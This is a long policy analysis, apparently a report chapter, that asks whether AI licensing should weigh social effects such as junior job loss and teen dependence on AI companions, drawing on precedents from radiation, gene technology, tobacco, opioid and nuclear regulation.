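Who bears the burden of proof matters only if social effects belong in a licensing test in the first place. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The tests that governments and companies use or propose ask whether a developer obeys the law, whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and how much money it has.
2. A developer can pass all of these tests and still cause large social effects.
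3. No other public body will deal with those effects in time.
4. The moment when a developer or a model enters the market is a good time to act.

If all four hold, the criteria for entry should include social effects.

Legal, technical and economic tests mostly do leave social effects out. The main exceptions are ARI's clause on manipulation and the European phrase about "society as a whole". American texts hardly have economic tests either, because they use money only as a threshold. Drafters knew about social effects when they left them out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunction and "systemic risks" that come from widespread use, such as mass job displacement. American drafters have written tests for misuse and malfunction and left systemic risks to others.

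### Two developers with the same results

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model of the same size. Examiners find that neither model will help make a nerve agent, that both resist the same share of attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that neither tries to avoid being shut down. Both companies publish a safety framework, report incidents on time and have never broken a law. Both have the same revenue and enough cash to pay a large claim for damages.

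Alder sells a research tool to 40,000 chemists, who use it to search the literature and plan experiments. Birch sells AI companions to four million teenagers. Each companion is available at any hour and remembers everything its user has told it. Users talk to their companions for an average of 90 minutes a day, a total of six million hours.

None of these facts would lead to different treatment of the two companies under California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft bill. Examiners look at the model and the company's safety procedures, not at what the company sells, to whom, or what its customers stop doing in order to use it.

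The example supports the second premise, but it does not show that Birch harms anyone. Some of the six million hours may replace sleep or time with friends, and others may replace television. The MIT and OpenAI trial studied adults, and it could not show that heavy use caused loneliness. Alder might even have the larger social effect, if its tool planned experiments well enough that laboratories stopped hiring junior chemists. Most readers will probably consider Alder harmless, and an authority that sorted applicants by type of product could make the same mistake.

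In the example, Birch also has its own frontier model. A real companion company might well rent one from a larger developer, and the frontier laws would then not apply to it. A social test for frontier developers would apply to the supplier instead, which may know little about the companion company's users.

### Whether stricter law would catch Birch

Defenders of the current tests can reply that Birch exposes a gap in the law on children's products, not in the licensing criteria. A legislature could require age checks and ban designs meant to make minors dependent, much as the Chinese draft on human-like services did for users in general. Birch would then fail an ordinary legal test.

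This is a good reply in Birch's case. Birch controls the features in question, its rivals would face the same rule, and the rule would still apply if Birch rented its model. But the new legal test would serve a social purpose, and someone would first have to decide that teenage dependence is serious enough to justify a ban, using the same thin evidence that makes a social criterion difficult.

The reply also works only if lawmakers can describe the conduct they want to stop. Suppose Birch checks ages, reminds users that they are talking to software and ends long sessions, and this cuts average use to 50 minutes a day. Birch would then obey every rule, but teenagers would still spend more than three million hours a day with its product.

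Or suppose Birch sells bookkeeping software instead, and the accountancy firms that buy it stop taking on trainees. Selling good bookkeeping software is not misconduct, so no sensible law would prohibit it. Stricter legal tests can therefore deal with the effects of a design choice, but the second premise still holds for effects that come from the lawful decisions of thousands of customers.

### The case for separate instruments

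Even if licensing tests leave out effects on trainee accountants, other parts of the law might protect them. Governments can tax the gains from AI and compensate people who lose by it. Labour law can regulate how employers introduce new software, consumer law can punish deceptive design, and competition law can stop one company from controlling what most people read. A licensing authority could then limit itself to dangers that examiners know how to test for.

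This approach does not require settling the economists' dispute over attribution, because an unemployed trainee can claim benefits whether she lost out to AI, remote work or a recession. It also reaches employers, who make the hiring decisions that an AI developer does not control.

Ball, whose 2025 paper proposed private certification, also argues that when the interests of one economic group conflict with those of society as a whole, weighing them is a political task for legislatures. If a regulator with a technical mandate makes the choice instead, legislators can avoid responsibility for it.

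Anthropic's own proposals make this separation. The page that presents Amodei's essay describes the testing plan and the jobs plan as "two sides of the same challenge". Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) also suggests a safeguard that would prevent the authority from putting a developer at a disadvantage on grounds unrelated to its models' results or capabilities in the four catastrophic risk areas. This would keep social effects out of enforcement, so an official could not, for example, hold back a model because employers would use it to replace trainees.

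The jobs plan is much wider. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) ties its measures to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would introduce the wage insurance and tax incentives that Amodei describes, and give more Americans investment accounts. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had exhausted their benefits or had documented a search for a first job without finding one. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the options would include a basic income and levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

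Anthropic reports encouraging results for wage insurance in the United States but weaker ones in Canada and Germany, and it warns that tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive companies. An earlier list of ideas, which Anthropic published without necessarily endorsing, also included taxes on automation.

Leaving social effects to other laws works only if those laws remain in force. Anthropic's framework would override state law only on catastrophic risk, and would not protect a compliant developer from other claims. By contrast, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that senators were negotiating in September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A broad override could remove state protections for workers or consumers without replacing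 them.

### Whether those instruments act too late

The usual reply is that taxes, benefits and lawsuits come after the damage is done. Anthropic's plan is open to this criticism because its main trigger is the unemployment rate. In the ADP payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations grew overall but fell among young workers, so the national unemployment rate could stay near 5% while this happens. The plan's payments to people who cannot find a first job start only at 10% unemployment, a level barely reached at the worst point of the 2007 to 2009 recession.

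Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and workforce participation. It notes that the existing programme for extending unemployment benefits, which dates from 1970, can start late and unevenly, and that some states took months to set up emergency extensions during the pandemic. It says investment accounts must begin before disruption is visible, because they take years to grow.

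Labour law has a similar gap. American law already requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but the requirement doesn't apply when a company leaves its trainee posts empty, because it lays nobody off.

New laws are also slow to pass. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Brookings, described the rush of proposals on AI and work as "a soup, not a plan". Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

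But a licensing law would have to pass the same Congress. Members who cannot agree on wage insurance are unlikely to agree on a licence with social criteria, so a fair comparison assumes that both laws pass or that neither does. Unemployment insurance already exists and pays without proof of what caused the job loss. A licensing authority would have to wait for evidence about a particular developer, and unemployment could rise before that evidence was gathered.

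The complaint about lateness is strongest where money cannot repair the loss. A benefit can replace a trainee's wages, but not the experience she would have gained in her first three years of work. A payment would do even less for a teenager who had come to depend on an AI companion. Amodei thinks that meaning and purpose matter more than income, and that policy cannot directly provide them. He wants policy to gain time by slowing job loss and supporting those affected. The third premise is therefore true of only some effects. Governments can deal reasonably well with lost income if they prepare the triggers in advance, but they have much weaker remedies for dependence or lost experience.

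Anthropic's separation is also incomplete. If unemployment reached about 10%, the company would support regulation and incentives for individual firms to manage the pace of job displacement, provided the rules applied to everyone. It does not say whether these are firms that make AI or firms that adopt it. A rule for the makers would be very close to a licence condition about a social effect.

### Why entry looks like the right moment

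Supporters of early action often cite the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei describes as the difficulty of anticipating a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Malgieri and Pasquale argue for checks before launch on the same grounds, since refusing approval at that stage takes nothing away from users.

Investors can also become an obstacle. An opinion article in Common Dreams in October argued that Congress should create a licence before frontier developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise more than $100 billion, and had committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it under non-cancellable contracts. The article argued that once pension funds hold the shares, millions of households will have a stake in opposing any slowdown. The article was about catastrophic risk, but the same shareholders would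 presumably resist limits on AI companions or office automation.

The dilemma also counts against acting at entry, because an authority knows least then. The biggest developers have already entered the market, so a new licensing law would have to admit OpenAI and Google more or less automatically or threaten to close services that hundreds of millions of people use. Requiring approval of each new model would give the authority a new decision to make, but a chatbot's social effects usually begin with earlier versions. These problems make entry a less attractive time to act than the fourth premise suggests, even before considering the objections specific to social criteria.

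### Political abuse

Criteria about society are easier to misuse than criteria about weapons. An examiner who fails a model for helping with a nerve agent can show the answers it gave, and another laboratory can repeat the test. An official who refuses a licence because a company damages "social cohesion" has no comparable evidence to show, so it is hard to tell an honest judgement from a pretext.

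The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses of the secret arrangements that followed the June export letter. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. The think tank also points to the administration's order against "woke AI" and its court fight to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It can easily imagine officials secretly demanding control over what a model says in return for permission to release it. A legal criterion about public opinion would let officials make that demand openly.

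The usual answer is better procedure. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic suggests that the authority might act only on a list of defined violations, not on its own view of the risk, and might have to go to court, as its November draft requires. Anthropic has an interest in these limits because it was the target in June, but they are sensible.

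Such protections depend on a definite legal standard. A judge can decide whether Birch gave minors a feature that the statute forbids, but can do little with a claim that Birch harmed society as a whole unless the statute says how to measure the harm. Even terms that seem concrete can be hard to define. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of which incidents count. The objection therefore holds against open-ended social criteria but not against narrow ones, though the narrow ones will capture less of the effect that worried people in the first place.

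### Free speech

The First Amendment creates a separate problem in the United States, because a developer could argue that a licence requires speech to be approved in advance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined which AI rules American courts would probably uphold. They regard a licence to release a model as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement for official permission before speaking. Courts may accept such a restraint if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

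It is unclear whether a model counts as speech. When Mark and Scher wrote, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software is speech or on the output of language models. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, and probably the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which communicate nothing to a human reader. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway.

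Much would then depend on whether a rule concerned the content of speech. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to rules about content, so the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Rules that don't depend on content face "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher think a licence aimed at catastrophic misuse could pass either test, since the Supreme Court has treated the fight against terrorism as an interest of the highest order.

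A criterion about public opinion has no such support. Refusing to license a model because it changes people's political views penalises speech for being persuasive. Mark and Scher note that propaganda is protected, and that no precedent allows the government to restrict speech simply because it is misinformation. An American authority could test how persuasive a model was and publish the result, but it would very probably lose in court if it refused a licence because of that result.

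The objection is weaker for jobs. A criterion about trainee hiring does not depend on the content of the model's output, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, and employment would presumably qualify too. The government would still have to show that refusing the licence would help trainees, which is difficult while the cause of the decline in their hiring is disputed.

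Companions fall between these cases. A limit on daily use resembles a rule about the time and manner of speech, while a ban on expressions of affection regulates content. Birch's users could also object, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If courts treated a companion's replies as speech, the government would probably have to justify any decision to refuse a licence. That would rule out the presumption Malgieri and Pasquale favour, under which the applicant must prove its case.

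### Incumbents and other interest groups

Every additional test costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Social criteria would add to the expense. If a year-long study of users cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of a developer's $10 billion budget, but 10% of the money of a start-up that had raised $50 million. Newcomers also have no users to study, unlike established companies, which have millions.

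Social effects grow with the number of users, so a company with 20,000 customers cannot change how a whole country hires or socialises. The law could exempt it from a social-effects test until it grows, as the Chinese draft on human-like services did. A safety regulator has less room for such exemptions, because one stolen copy of a dangerous model could do great damage. Exempting small companies from the social-effects test would, however, mean reviewing them once they are already successful instead of testing them at entry.

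Ball worries more about other interest groups than about the AI companies. He thinks teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could use a central AI regulator as a chokepoint to protect their own work. For example, they might lobby for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their profession. Social criteria would strengthen their position. An accountants' association could tell the regulator that bookkeeping software harms trainees, and could be right while also protecting its members' fees.

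Exempting small companies does not reduce this kind of pressure. Public hearings and written reasons for decisions would at least expose it, and the same groups already lobby legislators. But legislators, unlike regulators, have to defend the outcome at an election. Ball's objection still holds for effects on jobs, where almost every decision helps one group at another's expense.

### Expertise

Ball also doubts that government could do the work, because public agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly and Congress often underfunds them even when both parties support what they do. He cites the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able people.

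On social effects, governments start from a better position than Ball's examples suggest. They already employ labour economists, psychologists and statisticians, who know far more about hiring and loneliness than most officials know about AI-run cyberattacks. But they lack data on how people use the models. The critics and the companies largely agree here. Ball lists providing model usage information for labour market analysis among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility. Anthropic wants AI laboratories, including itself, to be required to report how customers deploy their models and what happens to the workforce. A duty to supply this information is probably the least contested social requirement a licence could include.

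More data and better-paid officials would not make predictions of social effects reliable. An official deciding before release would know less than the economists who still disagree about the fall in junior hiring. Amodei, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, makes the related point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs. The objection is therefore convincing against a test that requires applicants to forecast social effects, but much less convincing against a duty to help measure them.

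### Rivals who supply the same service

Refusing a company a license achieves little if its customers can easily switch. If Birch had a quarter of the AI companion market and nine in ten of its users moved to rivals, total use would fall by only 2.5%. Anthropic makes the same point about jobs, writing that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to those that do not. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it does not want to slow down alone, but the arithmetic supports it.

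The best reply is to apply the limits to every developer. The article in Common Dreams calls the race between developers a standard collective-action problem, in which each competitor would accept a limit if the others did. Law, monitoring and enforcement can solve such problems. If every companion service had to limit teenagers' use, Birch's users would have few similar services to move to, though some would use foreign services or run a model with public weights on their own computers. The article suggests verifying limits on frontier AI through the few factories that make the most advanced chips. That might work for training the largest models, but a companion can run on a much smaller one.

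A rule for everyone also makes it less useful to examine applicants one at a time. If four companies sell similar products with similar effects, a consistent authority must admit all of them or none. Refusing them all would ban a kind of product, and admitting them all on the same terms would be a general rule. A legislature could do either without licensing. Individual examination is worthwhile when an applicant differs from its rivals in a way that matters. For example, one company might supply 80% of the country's AI companions, or run an assistant that consistently favours one political party. Its users could less easily switch to an equivalent, so a decision about that one company could change the effect.

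## Regimes that weigh benefit and harm to society before entry

Officials in several countries already decide whether to admit a product or activity partly by its effects on people who will never use it. European radiation law, Norwegian gene technology law and American tobacco law all require such a test before entry. In two American cases, over opioid painkillers and the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, the law directed officials to a narrower question that left out social effects. These cases offer some evidence on the objections to social criteria for AI, chiefly that the criteria are vague and depend on predictions nobody can make.

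### Justification in radiation protection

Regulators assume that any dose of ionising radiation, however small, raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer. On this assumption, no safety limit can make a radioactive activity harmless, so somebody has to decide whether it is worth doing. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends that nobody adopt a new practice unless it brings the exposed people or society enough benefit to offset the harm it causes.

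Under the chapter *System of Radiation Protection* in the EU's Directive 2013/59/Euratom, governments may introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation only if they intend its benefit to individuals or society to outweigh the harm it may do to health. This requirement, called justification, is the first of three principles. The second, optimisation, requires operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, and the third caps the dose any one person may receive. A doll with a faintly radioactive glow could stay far below every dose limit and still fail the justification test, because harmless paint would serve the same purpose. The directive bans adding radioactive substances to toys and cosmetics.

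Article 19, *Justification of practices*, requires governments to decide whether a class or type of practice is justified before anyone adopts it. They must consider reviewing a practice when important new evidence appears about its consequences or about other technologies. In medicine, officials justify a type of scan, and doctors must then justify its use for each patient.

Britain applies the test through regulations from 2004, which it kept after leaving Euratom, the European nuclear body. A minister weighs the economic, social and other benefits of a new practice against its harm to health. If the benefits are greater, the minister makes the decision by issuing regulations, as the UK government (2010) explained in a note to one such set.

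This comparison defines benefits more broadly than harms. Almost anything valuable can count as a benefit, but health detriment means shorter or worse lives in a population exposed to radiation, for example through cancer. A reactor that divided a town or drove up its rents would cause no health detriment. In practice ministers also consider other drawbacks, such as harm to rivers and the cost of an accident, but the regulations require them to weigh the benefits against health detriment. The FRONTIER Act's test for AI safeguards has a similar imbalance.

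### How a minister justified a reactor

In June 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, asked the British government to justify a new generation of nuclear power stations. World Nuclear News' *UK justification decision sought for Rolls-Royce SMR* explains that a trade body can apply because any developer may rely on a justification decision. The association wanted a single decision for four designs. The government treated them as four separate practices, and in October 2010 the energy secretary approved two, including the EPR, a large reactor from the French company Areva.

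The association relied on two benefits, low-carbon electricity and a more secure supply. In the UK government's *Regulatory Justification decision on nuclear reactor* (2010), the energy secretary also counted jobs, skills and lower bills for households that struggle to pay for energy. The civil nuclear industry then employed 44,000 people. Energy companies planned to build 16 gigawatts of new reactors by 2025, and a skills body predicted that this would create 110,000 to 140,000 person-years of work, about three times as much as building the venues for the 2012 Olympics.

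The harm was easier to quantify. The association estimated that no member of the public would receive more than about 0.1 millisieverts a year from a new power station, roughly the dose from a return flight to New York. Government health advisers put the extra risk of fatal cancer from 1 millisievert a year at one in 20,000, which scales to one in 200,000 for 0.1 millisieverts. If 10,000 people received that dose every year, the expected toll would be one death every 20 years. Only the most exposed neighbours would receive that much.

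The energy secretary then had to compare a small risk of cancer with jobs and carbon emissions. He acknowledged that these were not obviously comparable, said this had not been an obstacle, and concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the detriments. He used no common unit and gave no weights, so a reader who cared more about nuclear waste than he did could not work out how much more it would have to matter to change the answer. That hardly affects a case with such a small dose and such large benefits, but it would be a serious weakness in a close case, such as a decision about AI and junior hiring.

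He also relied heavily on decisions that others would make later. No country had yet opened a permanent underground store for spent fuel, but he was confident that Britain would find a site and build one. He left landscape, wildlife and flooding to the planning authorities, who would consider each site. Some members of the public argued that renewable energy could cut emissions without the risk. He replied that justification was not a comparison between ways of producing energy, although he did compare nuclear power with other sources when he assessed its economic benefit.

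The forecasts have proved too optimistic about timing. When the government returned to the subject in March 2026, the first British EPRs were still under construction, and the 16 gigawatts due by 2025 had not been built. The delay postponed the radiation as well as the electricity, so the benefits may still outweigh the harm. But the jobs figure depended on the industry's own building plans, so an official who relied on it in a closer case would have counted jobs that did not arrive on time. The regulations let ministers reassess a practice when important new evidence appears, but set no deadline for doing so.

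### Who does the weighing

A minister who wants an activity to go ahead may not weigh it evenly. In 2010 the energy secretary's department listed justification among the "facilitative actions" it was taking to help companies build reactors. He did consult widely, receiving 196 written responses on the application and another 180 on the proposed decision, and the department held a one-day public event. The UK government (2010) then told Parliament that none of the evidence had caused it to question the result. Several people had asked for an inquiry under an independent chair, but the energy secretary refused because he thought it would not be expedient, according to the UK government's *Statement by Secretary of State on provision in Regulation 17(1)*.

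Since 2020 the environment secretary has made these decisions, which separates them from the department that promotes nuclear power. The separation is only partial, because the government as a whole can still have a stake in the outcome. For example, the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* reports that the state awarded Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and that a public body later chose it as preferred bidder for Britain's first small reactors. In November 2025, while the consultation on whether to justify the design was still open, the government announced that the first reactors were expected to go to Wylfa, on the Welsh island of Anglesey.

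That consultation asked the public whether the reactor was a new type of practice, whether the definition was suitable, and whether the application contained enough information, but not whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Fifty people and organisations replied. The government had expected to consult again on the proposed decision, as it did in 2009, but decided that the evidence was so clear that a second round was not worth the money. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, approved the reactor, and the UK government published *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026) on 13 March. Parliament still had to approve the regulations.

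Reynolds counted the project's jobs as a benefit, with up to 3,000 skilled workers on site at the peak of construction. She did not consider local impacts, which regulators assess separately for each site. If those workers moved to Anglesey and pushed up rents, the higher rents would not count against the reactor in the national test. Planning officials could consider the rents later, after the minister had decided that the reactor does more good than harm.

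The test may soon matter less, because a government-commissioned review proposed in November 2025 that the law should treat a reactor as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence, or a pass at the second stage of the regulators' design assessment. Burges Salmon's *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* quotes the recommendation. Planning officials weigh benefits against harm, but the design assessment covers safety, security and the environment. A reactor could therefore count as justified without anyone having assessed its benefits.

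Justification avoids the problem of customers switching to rivals, because the decision covers a class of activity and a refusal binds every company. British law also allows for constant updates, since the UK government's *Justification decision* for the EPR extends to later versions if the balance of benefits and detriments does not materially differ. An authority could approve AI companions for adults on similar terms, although it would need to judge which updates changed the balance.

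The measurement is harder to copy. Radiation officials can express the harm in millisieverts and draw on decades of research into what each dose does, but nobody has an equivalent unit for dependence on a chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would partly copy the test into AI law. Any law that did so would also have to count harms beyond health, because a test that weighed benefits against health alone would leave out trainee accountants, as the American bills do.

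### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norwegian law considers social effects when weighing both benefits and harms. The *Gene Technology Act* (1993) governs genetically modified organisms, such as crops with an added gene, and requires people to produce and use them in an "ethically justifiable and socially acceptable manner". Producers must also respect sustainable development and avoid harm to health and the environment. Haugen notes in *Genetic Technology and Food Security* that the Act stands out for adding benefit to society, ethics and sustainability to the usual concerns.

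Under Section 10 of the Norwegian Act, officials may approve the release of a modified organism only if there is no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development. Read literally, the Act bars a harmful plant whatever its benefits and allows officials to refuse a harmless one that does too little good. Radiation law, by contrast, allows a large enough benefit to outweigh some harm.

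Suppose a company wants to import cut carnations into Norway that carry a gene turning them purple. They pose almost no risk, so the decision depends on their value to society. One official may say that people enjoy them, and another that florists already sell plenty of flowers. Or suppose the product is grain from maize that tolerates a weedkiller Norwegian farmers may not use. Importing the grain would not endanger Norwegian fields, but officials could object that Norway would be paying farmers abroad to do what it forbids at home. A regulator limited to health and the environment inside Norway would have no ground for refusing either product.

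Applicants have to address these questions themselves, and the duty extends beyond crops. Under the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Required documentation*, companies whose medicines contain genetically modified viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells) must submit an assessment of ethics, sustainability and benefit to society. The guidance for such assessments includes questions about whether people need the product, whether it is better than existing ones, and whether making it will create jobs or cause problems for existing producers. None of the American texts on frontier AI includes such a direct question to developers about employment. But a company is unlikely to report that its product is not needed, so the answers are useful only if officials can check them.

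The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, which advises the government, has criticised the criteria as unclear. It wrote that it was "not self-evident" how officials should apply them in practice, and that the Board itself had never tried to define them precisely. It could not tell from the Act's drafting history whether benefit and sustainability were additional requirements. If they are, the purple carnation fails unless somebody shows that it benefits society. If they are only considerations to weigh, officials could approve it because there are few objections to it.

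A committee appointed by the Norwegian government to review the law reported in 2023, thirty years after the Act passed. All its members thought that officials should assess sustainability, benefit to society and ethics when they decide on living modified organisms, but they disagreed on several points about how future rules should do this. Officials have both approved and refused releases of modified plants under the Act, so its vagueness has not made it unworkable, but it has left the hardest judgements to whoever handles each application. One remedy would be to have people trained in ethics do the ethical assessment and to involve users, non-users and interest groups. This would make the judgements better informed but would not settle what counts as a benefit.

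Norway can keep these criteria only because it has an exemption. As a member of the European Economic Area, it must generally adopt EU directives, but according to Haugen, the agreement lets it apply its own law on genetically modified organisms. An American state that wanted similar criteria for AI would need an exemption from any federal law that broadly overrode state rules.

### Tobacco and people who do not smoke

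Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, American officials must answer a narrower social question, which they can do partly by counting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Perry, Wesneski and Chapla explain in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications...* that the agency considers risks and benefits to "the population as a whole". It has to estimate whether tobacco users will stop and whether non-users will start.

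A test based on the individual user would not work here, because the same e-cigarette can help a long-term smoker who switches to it completely and harm a teenager who would otherwise never have used nicotine. Suppose a mango-flavoured product would lead 20,000 adult smokers to switch and 60,000 teenagers to start. If each switch prevents five times as much illness as each new teenage user adds, the benefit offsets the harm from 100,000 teenage users and the product passes. If the ratio is only two, the benefit offsets the harm from 40,000 and the product fails. Congress did not set this ratio, so officials have to estimate it from evidence.

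The agency has been strict about that evidence. In 2021 it denied more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Companies file separately for different flavours and strengths, so one firm can account for many of them. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C.*, the FDA concluded that flavours drive young people to start using e-cigarettes and become addicted. It therefore wanted strong evidence that a flavoured product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one did. A randomised trial or a study that followed users over time could provide this, but few applicants had such evidence. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised only a few dozen e-cigarettes, none of them in fruit or dessert flavours.

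Two of the refused companies argued that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. The agency's earlier guidance had suggested that long-term studies might not be necessary, and had said that a company's marketing plan for keeping its products away from minors was critical. Officials then rejected applications for lack of strong studies and, to save time, did not read those plans. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called this a "surprise switcheroo" and set the refusals aside.

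On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the FDA. It found the refusals consistent with the agency's earlier guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours and types of device, as 600 Camp's *FDA “In Bounds” in Vape Case* (2025) describes. The Court sent back the question of whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' plans was harmless, as explained in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2025) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies. The FDA had refused other manufacturers after reading essentially the same plans.

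The justices ruled only on whether the FDA had treated applicants fairly, because the law leaves it to the agency to decide whether flavoured e-cigarettes do more harm than good. The ruling is good news for anyone who wants a social criterion to survive in court, because "the population as a whole" is hardly more precise than "benefit to society". The FDA's standard works better because it is tied to health and because researchers can survey how many teenagers use e-cigarettes. The agency also had decades of research on nicotine, and no applicant could claim that vaping was speech.

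The tobacco figures also suggest that few AI developers would be licensed if they had to prove a social benefit. Nearly every tobacco applicant failed when it bore the burden of proof and had to supply long-term studies. That may be the right result for nicotine. An equivalent test for Birch, the imaginary company that sells AI companions to teenagers, would weigh the benefit to lonely users who felt better against the harm to users who became dependent. An official could count the users under 18 but could not yet tell how much harm, if any, each had suffered, so refusing Birch would mean presuming harm. Despite the tobacco refusals, shops have gone on selling many flavoured e-cigarettes that the FDA never authorised.

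### Opioids and the individual patient

The FDA considers non-smokers when it assesses tobacco, but it long judged opioid painkillers mainly by their effect on patients. When it approved OxyContin in 1995, the legal test was whether the drug was safe and effective for people who took it as the label directed. That test suits most medicines, such as blood pressure pills, because one person's use rarely affects other people.

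Opioids often affect people other than the patient. The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) describes how many lawfully dispensed pills reach people who were not prescribed them, including buyers on the illegal market. Addiction and overdose then harm families and communities too. Trials before approval could hardly have shown this, because they last weeks or months and follow patients under medical supervision. The wider damage depended on how companies marketed the drugs, how freely doctors prescribed them and what happened to the leftover pills. AI evaluators face the same difficulty with a model's effects on hiring.

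The FDA asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to help it develop a formal method for adding societal considerations to its decisions on opioids. The request was part of an action plan that the agency launched in early 2016. In July 2017, the Academies' committee urged the agency to weigh effects on a patient's household and the wider community, including crime and unemployment, and to consider how a new drug might change the illegal market. It wanted the agency to consider these social effects both when deciding whether to approve a drug and when monitoring it afterwards.

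The FDA had already acted in June 2017, when it asked the maker of Opana ER, a long-acting opioid, to stop selling it because people were injecting the drug and spreading HIV and hepatitis C. The company complied. In June 2019 the FDA published draft guidance explaining that it would consider an opioid's wider effect on public health, including misuse by people other than the patient. Such guidance does not bind companies or the agency, and the legal standard for approving a medicine did not change. The FDA had found a way to consider social harm under a law written for individual patients, more than twenty years after approving OxyContin.

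The narrower test had a reasonable justification. If officials refuse a painkiller because other people may steal or resell it, a cancer patient suffers because of what strangers might do. Any social criterion creates this conflict when a product helps its user but may harm others. An adult whose AI companion makes him less lonely could fairly ask why he should lose it to protect teenagers. Officials can sometimes avoid the choice by restricting who can get the product or how they get it, which usually means imposing duties after entry.

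### Fear at Three Mile Island

In the opioid case the FDA's own officials wanted to look further, whereas at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, residents tried to make a reluctant regulator do so. In March 1979 the plant's second reactor partially melted down, and many people living nearby left their homes. The first reactor, which had a similar design, was not running at the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut while officials investigated whether it could run safely.

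People Against Nuclear Energy, a residents' association, opposed the restart. According to the case text on FindLaw, the group argued that it would cause severe psychological damage to people nearby and harm the "stability, cohesiveness, and well-being" of their communities. The Commission held long hearings on technical and managerial questions but refused to take evidence on these psychological and social effects. The appeals court ruled against the Commission in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which OpenJurist reproduces, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1983.

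The argument depended on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Act's stated goals include human health and welfare. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen to pursue those goals by protecting the physical environment. An agency therefore has to study only effects that have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in that environment. The Court compared this requirement to the rule in injury lawsuits that a defendant is not liable for every remote consequence of an act.

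Restarting the reactor would change the physical environment in some ways, for example by releasing heat and small amounts of radiation, and the Commission had considered those effects. The residents' distress would instead come from perceiving the risk of another accident that the restart would create. The justices held that agencies need not evaluate the effects of "risk, *qua* risk", meaning risk in itself, because a risk is not a change in the physical environment. The distress might be real and severe, but its causal connection to the restart was too remote.

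The justices also worried that agencies would have to acquire psychiatric expertise that had little to do with their work, and that officials would struggle to tell whether people's health was suffering or they simply disliked a policy that elected politicians had adopted. The Court thought such disagreement belonged in politics. The same worry applies to a criterion about public opinion in AI law, since opponents of a company could present their dislike of it as social harm.

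The ruling does not exclude all psychological harm. *Psychological harm after PANE*, an article on the case, argues that the opinion supports a general duty to consider psychological effects when the causal link is close enough. If a federal project subjected a neighbourhood to constant noise and residents became ill from the strain, their illness would result from a physical change. The residents of Three Mile Island lost because their distress came from the risk of another accident, rather than from a physical change.

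The Court was interpreting a statute, so Congress could have told the Commission to consider fear and community cohesion, and could give a similar instruction for AI. Without one, an agency that followed the 1983 reasoning would study the noise and heat from a federally approved data centre, because these change the physical environment. It would have no duty to consider whether the models running there made it harder for graduates to find work.

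## Regimes that attach social duties to the licence

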